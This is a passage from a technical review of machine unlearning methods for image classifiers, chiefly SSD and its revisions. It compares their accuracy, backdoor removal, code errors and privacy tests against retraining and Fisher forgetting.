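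Two other methods from 2023 use Fisher scores to choose which weights to change. One-shot unlearning with mnemonic codes adds noise to the weights most sensitive to the unwanted class. It computes the scores from a synthetic signal for each class instead of stored training data. DeepClean compares scores on the forget and retain sets, as SSD does, but resets the selected weights and retrains them.

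### Results on image classifiers

Foster and colleagues tested SSD on two image networks, ResNet18 with 11 million weights and a Vision Transformer with 85 million. The table gives percentages for ResNet18 on three tasks. In CIFAR-20, rockets belong to a broader class of vehicles, so a retrained model can still classify some of them correctly. The attack rate is the share of the forget set that a membership inference attack identifies as training data.

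| Task | Model | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket class, CIFAR-100 | Original | 76.27 | 80.90 | 93.40 |
| | Retrained | 72.83 | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| | Fisher forgetting | 1.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | SSD | 74.54 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| Rockets within vehicles, CIFAR-20 | Original | 82.54 | 79.34 | 89.40 |
| | Retrained | 81.54 | 10.74 | 3.85 |
| | Fisher forgetting | 5.20 | 0.78 | 43.40 |
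| | SSD | 82.43 | 2.17 | 10.80 |
| 100 random images, CIFAR-10 | Original | 90.71 | 95.30 | 75.78 |
| | Retrained | 91.45 | 94.10 | 74.22 |
| | Fisher forgetting | 12.74 | 11.85 | 46.59 |
| | SSD | 88.68 | 93.61 | 72.65 |

On the rocket class, SSD changed only 1.7% of the weights and came close to retraining on all three measures. Its retain accuracy was higher than the retrained model's, but this is weak evidence that SSD beats retraining. Removing 1% of the data should not lower accuracy by 3.4 points, so the retrained model was probably not trained as well as the original. On the Vision Transformer, SSD kept accuracy at 88.90%, compared with 88.88% originally, and again reduced accuracy on rockets to zero.

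Foster and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ using only rockets and one CIFAR-20 class of vehicles, so the settings may have favoured those classes. When they applied the same settings to the CIFAR-100 class "baby", ResNet18's retain accuracy fell from 76.38% to 44.05%. Increasing $\alpha$ from 10 to 20 raised it to 72.98%.

SSD sometimes removed too little from the Vision Transformer. After SSD was used to remove the CIFAR-20 class of electrical devices, the model still classified 53.53% of them correctly, while the retrained model classified none correctly. Yet the attack rate was only 1.32%, below the retrained model's 9.82%. A low attack rate is therefore poor evidence that a model has forgotten a class.

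SSD can also forget too much. After it removed images of babies from the people class in CIFAR-20, ResNet18 classified 8.85% of those images correctly, compared with 80.03% after retraining. Foster and colleagues warn that competing methods risk the Streisand effect by pushing accuracy far below that of a retrained model, and SSD also pushed accuracy far below that level in this test.

The test on 100 random images reveals little about unlearning, because the original model, with nothing unlearned, matched the retrained model's attack rate at least as closely as SSD did. The original model's rate was 1.56 points above the retrained model's, and SSD's was 1.57 points below it. On the Vision Transformer, the rates were 90.76% for the original model, 91.77% after retraining and 85.54% after SSD.

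### Was the comparison with Fisher forgetting fair?

In all these tests, Fisher forgetting reduced the network's accuracy almost to chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100, 5% on CIFAR-20 and 10% on CIFAR-10. Golatkar and colleagues had reported much milder damage, with an error of 8% on the retain set, but they started from pretrained networks, which need less noise. Too much noise would ruin any network, and Foster and colleagues describe a search for SSD's settings but not for the strength of the noise in Fisher forgetting.

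Results from other groups depend heavily on the network and dataset. When Liu and colleagues added the noise to a ResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the other classes fell from 85.0% to 78.1%. On a GoogLeNet with CIFAR-100, it fell from 74.0% to 20.5%. A few epochs of fine-tuning restored both networks almost to the level of retrained networks. However, fine-tuning requires the retain set, which SSD was designed to do without.

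In *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) later compared both methods with their own on several networks and datasets, and found the reverse ranking. Fisher forgetting kept 97% to almost 100% accuracy on the retain set, while SSD's average accuracy fell to between 1% and 24%. In one test, they removed 100 images from a single class of house numbers. Fisher forgetting's accuracy on those images was within 0.09 points of the retrained model's, compared with 0.25 points for their own method, but it took more than twice as long as retraining.

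These figures also need caution. Some columns in the results are identical for different datasets, and Newatia and colleagues report tuned settings for their own method but none for SSD in these tests. In the tests where the forget set was 10% of the data, SSD would have changed nothing with exact averages and $\alpha=10$, so its collapse suggests that they used a lower threshold or averaged the scores differently. In separate experiments on corrupted data, with settings chosen by grid search, SSD mostly kept its accuracy. The two papers suggest that both methods can ruin a network when badly tuned, but neither shows which is better when both are well tuned.

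SSD's speed advantage is clearer. To forget the CIFAR-100 rocket class with ResNet18, SSD took 120 seconds, compared with 1,805 for retraining and 28,744 for Fisher forgetting. Loading and evaluating the original model took 111 seconds, so SSD itself needed about nine. Storing $F_D$ in advance saves about 84% of those nine seconds.

Much of Fisher forgetting's slowness probably comes from how the code computes the scores. It took roughly 3,200 seconds on CIFAR-10, 6,000 on CIFAR-20 and 29,000 on CIFAR-100. The running time is nearly proportional to the number of classes, as expected if the code computes a separate gradient for every possible label of every image. Drawing one label per image from the model's predictions would avoid most of this work.

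### Limits and two revisions

Foster and colleagues acknowledge three main limits. SSD offers no mathematical guarantee that it has removed an example, and poor settings can damage the model. It also has no repair step, so accuracy on the retained data begins to fall after a finite number of requests. They published two revisions in 2024, one to remove the need for labels and the other to choose the settings automatically.

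SSD uses the empirical Fisher, so it needs labels, and its ratio depends on how well the model fits each set. In the one-weight model from the start, with $x=2$, suppose the true label gets a probability of 0.9 on the forget set and 0.99 on the retain set. The empirical Fisher scores then differ by a factor of 100, and the true Fisher scores by a factor of about nine. A high ratio may therefore partly reflect examples that the model fits less well.

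Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024), in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, replaced the Fisher scores with a measure of how much each weight affects the size of the model's output $f(x)$:

$$\Omega_i=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N\left|\frac{\partial\,\|f(x_k)\|^2}{\partial\theta_i}\right|$$

Like EWC, the measure comes from continual learning. Suppose a network's two outputs are 3 and 1, and they change by 0.2 and −0.1 per unit change in a weight. The derivative of the output vector's squared length is $2(3\times0.2-1\times0.1)=1$. If the rates of change are 0.1 and −0.3 instead, the derivative is zero, even though increasing the weight moves the outputs towards the first class and away from the second. The measure therefore misses weights that change the balance between outputs without changing the vector's length.

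The revised method, Loss-Free SSD, computes $\Omega$ on the forget set and the full set, then selects and shrinks weights by SSD's rule. It matched SSD on most classes and did better on some. On the Vision Transformer, it reduced accuracy on the CIFAR-100 class "lamp" to zero, where SSD had left 36.89%. It still depends on the threshold, as the results for the rocket class on ResNet18 show:

| | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=5$ | $\alpha=10$ | $\alpha=25$ | $\alpha=50$ |
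|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain accuracy (%) | 16.9 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 76.1 | 76.3 |
| Forget accuracy (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 71.9 |
| Attack rate (%) | 26.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29.4 |

The other revision, adaptive SSD, addresses this dependence. Schoepf and colleagues found that the useful range of $\alpha$ for SSD was about 10 to 80 for rockets as a CIFAR-100 class, but only 5 to 25 for the same images within CIFAR-20. They therefore fixed $\lambda$ at 1 and chose $\alpha$ from the ratios themselves, as the percentile

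$$p=100-\log\left(1+100\,\frac{|D_f|}{|D|}\right)$$

The printed formula for $\alpha$ takes this percentile of $F_D/F_f$, but the selection rule requires $F_f/F_D$. If the logarithm is natural, the formula selects the top 0.7% of weights for a forget set of 1% of the data, and the top 2.4% for one of 10%. Schoepf and colleagues make the number of selected weights grow more slowly than the forget set because they assume that similar examples share weights. The formula is a rule of thumb, and it selects the same number of weights whether or not the model memorised the forget set.

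Adaptive SSD avoided the worst failures. Retain accuracy was 76.10% after it removed the "baby" class, and the Vision Transformer's accuracy on electrical devices fell to zero. However, it reduced accuracy too much on images of the sea within CIFAR-20. A retrained ResNet18 classified 91.47% of them correctly, compared with 75.35% after SSD and 34.20% after adaptive SSD.

Schoepf and colleagues also used adaptive SSD to remove deliberately mislabelled records from networks that predict delivery delays. With 5% of labels wrong, adaptive SSD raised a medium-sized network's test accuracy from 86.70% to 87.42%, while retraining gave 86.69%. Such small gains are hard to interpret because the original network's accuracy also rose slightly as the share of wrong labels increased. With 10% of labels wrong, adaptive SSD reduced the largest network's accuracy from 86.56% to 82.53%. They attribute the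 drop to the lack of a repair step, which also limits how many requests SSD can process.

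## 2024 to 2026: Independent tests of what the methods forget

A developer who discovers poisoned images in a training set will rarely find all of them. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning methods could repair a model when the forget set held only some of the bad data. They call this task corrective unlearning. It aims to restore correct behaviour and doesn't have to hide that the model once trained on the images.

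### Removing a backdoor when most of the poison is hidden

In their main test, Goel and colleagues added a white patch covering 0.3% of the pixels to the corner of each of 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 1% of the total, and labelled them as class zero. A network trained on these images learns a backdoor, which means it tends to assign any image with the patch to class zero. They then gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images and measured how often the repaired network correctly classified new images with the patch.

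Retraining without the identified images, the usual standard for unlearning, left the backdoor intact when the developer had found less than 80% of the poisoned images. The network learned the backdoor again from the poisoned images still in the retain set. A retrained model is therefore a sensible standard only when the forget set contains everything that should be removed.

SSD removed the backdoor when given only 50 of the 500 poisoned images. It shrinks weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the full set, and it never trains on the contaminated data. Suppose a weight scores 2 on poisoned images and 0 on all others. Poisoned images make up 1% of the full set, so the weight's score there is $0.01\times2=0.02$. The ratio of the two scores is 100 whether the developer has found 50 poisoned images or all 500.

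The repair reduced accuracy on clean images by an average of 8.94 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.25 on CIFAR-100. The results were also very sensitive to the settings, and Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations for each result.

SSD failed completely on their other test, in which they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs or, on CIFAR-100, half the maples and half the oaks. They argue that a backdoor ties one visual feature to one wrong label through a few weights, whereas swapped labels affect many weights slightly. The importance ratios support this. Some reached about 800 for the backdoor, but none reached 200 for the swapped labels.

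On CIFAR-10, however, the swaps affected ten times as many images as the backdoor. A larger forget set lowers the limit on the ratio, which could produce this gap by itself. But SSD also failed on CIFAR-100, where both manipulations affected 1% of the data, so the size of the forget set cannot fully explain the gap.

Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), who developed SSD, replied with a revised method in *Potion*. They argue that part of the damage came from the way Goel and colleagues chose the settings. The search rewarded settings that changed the network's answer on as many identified images as possible. But some poisoned images really belonged to class zero, so their labels were correct, and the only way to change those answers was to damage the network. Potion instead lowers the threshold in small steps and stops when accuracy on the identified images, measured against their poisoned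 labels, falls to 20% of its starting value.

Schoepf and colleagues also blame scores close to zero, which are unreliable. If a weight's true score on the full set is 0.01 but the estimate is 0.0001, its ratio is 100 times too high and SSD may shrink a weight the network needs. Potion therefore replaces the Fisher score with the measure from Loss-Free SSD, but uses the length of the output vector $f$ instead of its squared length. The derivative of the squared length is $2\|f\|$ times the derivative of the length, so squaring gives more influence to examples with large outputs. For outputs of 3 and 1, if the derivative of the squared length is 1, the derivative of the length is 0.16.

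The table gives averages over both CIFAR datasets, three amounts of poison and ten levels of detection. "Poison healed" is accuracy on images with the white patch, as a percentage of the accuracy of a network retrained without any poison.

| Method | Poison healed (%) | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 18.24 | 0.00 |
| Retraining without the identified images | 40.68 | +0.04 |
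| SSD, original search | 83.41 | −5.68 |
| SSD, Potion's search | 87.52 | −3.76 |
| Loss-Free SSD, Potion's search | 92.49 | −2.62 |
| Full Potion | 93.72 | −1.41 |

The new search improved SSD by about four points, and dropping the Fisher score added another five. The difference was greater when the developer had found only one poisoned image, with full Potion healing 68% of the poison while SSD with Fisher scores left the network at 18.24%, the same as no unlearning. The output-based measure was therefore better than Fisher information at finding the backdoor. Neither paper shows how these methods would perform against an attacker who knows about SSD and spreads the backdoor over many weights.

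### An error in the code and the luck of the training run

Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, found that SSD's released code averages the gradients in each batch before squaring them. Gradients of +1 and −1 for the same weight therefore cancel, and the weight scores 0 instead of 1.

Programmers use the same shortcut for EWC, where a larger $\lambda$ can make up for scores that are too small. The shortcut is more harmful in SSD, which depends on the ratio of two scores. Suppose every forget-set example has a gradient of +1, while +1 and −1 are equally common in each batch of the full set. The correct score is 1 on both sets, so the ratio is 1. The shortcut gives 1 on the forget set and 0 on the full set, so the ratio is infinite and exceeds its limit.

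Gradients from images of one class probably tend to push a weight in the same direction, while those from a mixture of classes cancel. If so, larger batches should inflate the ratios and make SSD shrink more weights. Results in *UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) mostly fit this. With SSD's default settings, removing the CIFAR-100 class "baby" left 72.8% accuracy on the other classes with batches of 64, 6.1% with batches of 256 and 2.0% with batches of 512. The class "lamp" showed the same trend, but a CIFAR-20 class of electrical devices did not.

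Lanyon and colleagues corrected the code and tested both the original and corrected versions on 75 ResNet-18 networks per dataset. The networks differed only in their training seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The table gives the variance in accuracy across these networks, in squared percentage points. A subclass is a group such as rockets within the CIFAR-20 class of vehicles.

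| Method and task | Forget accuracy, released code | Forget accuracy, corrected | Retain accuracy, released code | Retain accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, whole class | 0.119 | 455 | 120 | 93 |
| SSD, subclass | 6.2 | 295 | 22.7 | 0.6 |
| Loss-Free SSD, whole class | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 0.06 |
| Loss-Free SSD, subclass | 0.07 | 43.6 | 10.7 | 0.12 |

The correction made retain accuracy more stable in every row, but it raised the variance of SSD's forget accuracy on whole classes from 0.119 to 455, a standard deviation of about 21 points. The corrected method therefore forgot a class in some networks and left much of it in others. Lanyon and colleagues report that the correction improved stability and brought results closer to retraining overall, but they measured stability by retain accuracy. They also kept the old threshold of 10, although they say the corrected scores need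 a new one.

The limit on the ratio may be part of the cause, though this is an inference that Lanyon and colleagues did not test. With correct averages, no ratio can exceed 20 for a CIFAR-20 class, so a threshold of 10 is half the maximum. Small differences between training runs could then determine whether SSD selects enough weights. But the variance was also high for subclasses, where the limit is 100, so something else must contribute.

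These figures also weaken earlier comparisons. Researchers commonly train one network and repeat the unlearning several times, as the SSD papers did. If they train $I$ networks and unlearn each $J$ times, the variance of their average result is

$$\frac1I\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ is the variance between trained networks and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ is the variance between unlearning runs on the same network. Increasing $J$ reduces only the second term. Corrected SSD gives the same result every time on the same network, so its second term is zero and repetition is useless. For the whole-class task, Lanyon and colleagues estimate that a 95% confidence interval two points wide for forget accuracy would require about 1,750 trained networks on average.

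### Five images of a class

Muizz and colleagues tested SSD against their own method, UnAct, which weakens the units in a network's last layers that respond most strongly to the forget images. They measured each method's distance from retraining as the sum of the gaps in retain and forget accuracy. When SSD was given all 5,000 images of a CIFAR-10 class, its average distance was 0.29 points. With five images, it was 89.85, compared with 67.07 for Loss-Free SSD and 0.21 for UnAct. Retuning SSD's threshold using the retrained model reduced its distance only to 87.47.

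In the test, a method must remove a whole class after seeing five examples of it. Someone who asks a company to delete five photographs of cats does not expect its model to stop recognising cats, so a method that leaves the class intact may still have met that request. But SSD also lowered some networks' accuracy on the other classes, by as much as 85 points on CIFAR-10, which would be unacceptable for any request.

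A likely reason is that five images give very noisy scores. For example, a weight whose squared gradient is 1 on one image in a thousand and 0 on the rest has a full-set score of 0.001. If one of those rare images is among the five, the weight's forget-set score is 0.2, which is 200 times its full-set score. SSD would then shrink the weight even if the weight had no special connection with the class. The backdoor test was easier because every poisoned image contained the same white patch.

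When forgetting a whole class, SSD worked well only with a threshold below the limit on the ratio. The best thresholds were 8 on CIFAR-10, 15 on CIFAR-20 and 50 on CIFAR-100, where the limits are 10, 20 and 100. On CIFAR-10, with the same batch size, raising the threshold from 8 to 10 increased the distance from 0.29 to 93.49. The original network's distance was 93.72, so SSD was doing almost nothing. The batch scores could have exceeded the limit, but evidently they seldom did so by much.

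SSD also had trouble with repeated requests. Muizz and colleagues used it to remove five CIFAR-10 classes in succession, recomputing the scores each time. The network still correctly classified 47.7% of images from the classes requested so far after the second request, and 76.1% after the fifth. Those are roughly the averages expected if SSD had removed the first class and left the rest intact. Accuracy on the remaining classes stayed near 95%. On CIFAR-100, SSD removed all five classes almost completely and kept 77.1% accuracy on the rest, better than UnAct's 70.8%.

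### A class can vanish from the outputs and stay in the network

Muizz and colleagues also tried disabling the output for the unwanted class, much as the hiding baseline did in 2019. On CIFAR-10, this method's distance from retraining was 0.09 points, smaller than SSD's and almost equal to UnAct's. A small distance therefore shows only that the network no longer predicts the class.

They then looked for the class inside the networks by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the values entering the final layer. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it gives a random image of the class a higher score than a random image of another class. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. After every method, the AUROC rounded to at least 0.98.

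This result alone doesn't prove that traces of the forgotten images remain. The probe also scored between 0.956 and 0.977 on retrained networks that had never seen the class, because features learned from dogs and horses also help separate cats. Still, the probe scored 0.992 on CIFAR-10 after SSD, the same as on the original network.

Relearning tests give stronger evidence. Muizz and colleagues fine-tuned Vision Transformers on five images of the forgotten class per step, mixed with retained images. After five steps, accuracy on the forgotten class was 33.6% for the SSD network, 87.3% for the UnAct network and zero for the retrained network. The SSD network's accuracy on the class was already 14.2% before fine-tuning, so part of the 33.6% comes from incomplete forgetting. On the ResNets, where both methods had reduced accuracy on the class to zero, it also rose much faster than in a retrained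 network.

Muizz and colleagues used one training seed and chose every method's settings on the test images, so their ranking of SSD and UnAct is uncertain. These weaknesses matter less for the result with the disabled output, which depends on neither method.

### People whom the average hides

Membership inference attacks can reveal traces of forgotten data that accuracy misses, but an average attack rate is hard to interpret. Hsu and colleagues removed half of one CIFAR-10 class and trained an attack to tell training images from test images by the network's output probabilities. It labelled 94.9% of the forget set as training data after SSD and 77.5% after retraining. The retrained network had never seen those images, so the attack was wrong about most of them, and only the difference between the two rates is informative.

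Other measures in the same test seem to conflict. After SSD, the network misclassified 66.5% of the forgotten images, compared with 9.5% for the retrained network, so by accuracy it forgot far too much. Yet it relearned them in only 7.3 epochs, compared with 17.3 for the retrained network, which suggests that it still held some information about them.

Fisher forgetting erred in the opposite direction in a smaller test on five classes, where the attack labelled 52.7% of the forget set as training data, compared with 73.0% after retraining. A rate so far below the retrained network's may indicate the Streisand effect.

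Even a perfect match between the average rates can hide a serious leak. Suppose 1,000 people have had their records removed, and an attacker can identify 10 of them with certainty but has to guess about the other 990. The attack is right 50.5% of the time on average, which looks like guessing, even though 10 people have no protection. Those 10 people probably have unusual records, because a model has to memorise what it can't infer from other examples.

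Per-example attacks address this by estimating how the model would normally respond to one particular record. The attacker trains some shadow models that learn the record and then unlearn it, and others that never see it. If confidence in the correct label is usually about 0.8 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, a confidence of 0.79 suggests that the target model once trained on the record. For an easier record, both groups might give 0.99, and the same 0.79 would not support that conclusion, a difference that a single confidence threshold for all records would miss.

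Hayes and colleagues adapted such an attack to unlearning in 2024 and found that existing methods leaked more than earlier tests had suggested. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, argue that this test still understated the risk because it used randomly chosen records, so they targeted vulnerable ones. Against a method based on gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the forget set, their attack identified at least 20% of the targeted CIFAR images while wrongly flagging 1% of images that had never been in the training data. Guessing would identify 1%. For seven-token sequences from Wikipedia text, the attack identified 54%.

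Those results show that the average attack rates in the original SSD papers are too weak as evidence to support a claim of privacy. They don't measure how exposed people would be after SSD or Fisher forgetting, which change a model differently.

Naderloui and colleagues also measure privacy separately from how closely unlearning imitates retraining, two questions that earlier tests often merged. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. The privacy attack tries to distinguish a forgotten record from one the model never saw, while the second attack tries to distinguish the unlearned model's response from a retrained model's.

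The strongest per-example attacks train new shadow models for each record, which can take more computation than the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that takes less computation because it needs only one shadow model. The test places the unlearned model's response to a record on a scale between the responses of the original model and a model trained without that record.

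The scale uses $-\log(-\log p)$, where $p$ is the model's confidence in the correct label, which spreads out values close to 1. If the shadow model gives 0.60, the original 0.99 and the unlearned model 0.90, the transformed values are 0.67, 4.60 and 2.25. The unlearned model is about 40% of the way from never having been trained on the record to having fully learned it. The full method compares the response with estimated distributions at many points along the scale and combines the results into a score from 0 to 1.

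The same score can detect harm to people who did not request deletion. Wang and colleagues call it under-unlearning when a forgotten record keeps some influence, and over-unlearning when a retained record loses some. They found both problems among recent approximate methods, and both can occur in the same model. A method that changes thousands of weights may affect a few retained records much more than the rest, so average retain accuracy can hide over-unlearning, just as an average attack rate can hide an exposed individual.
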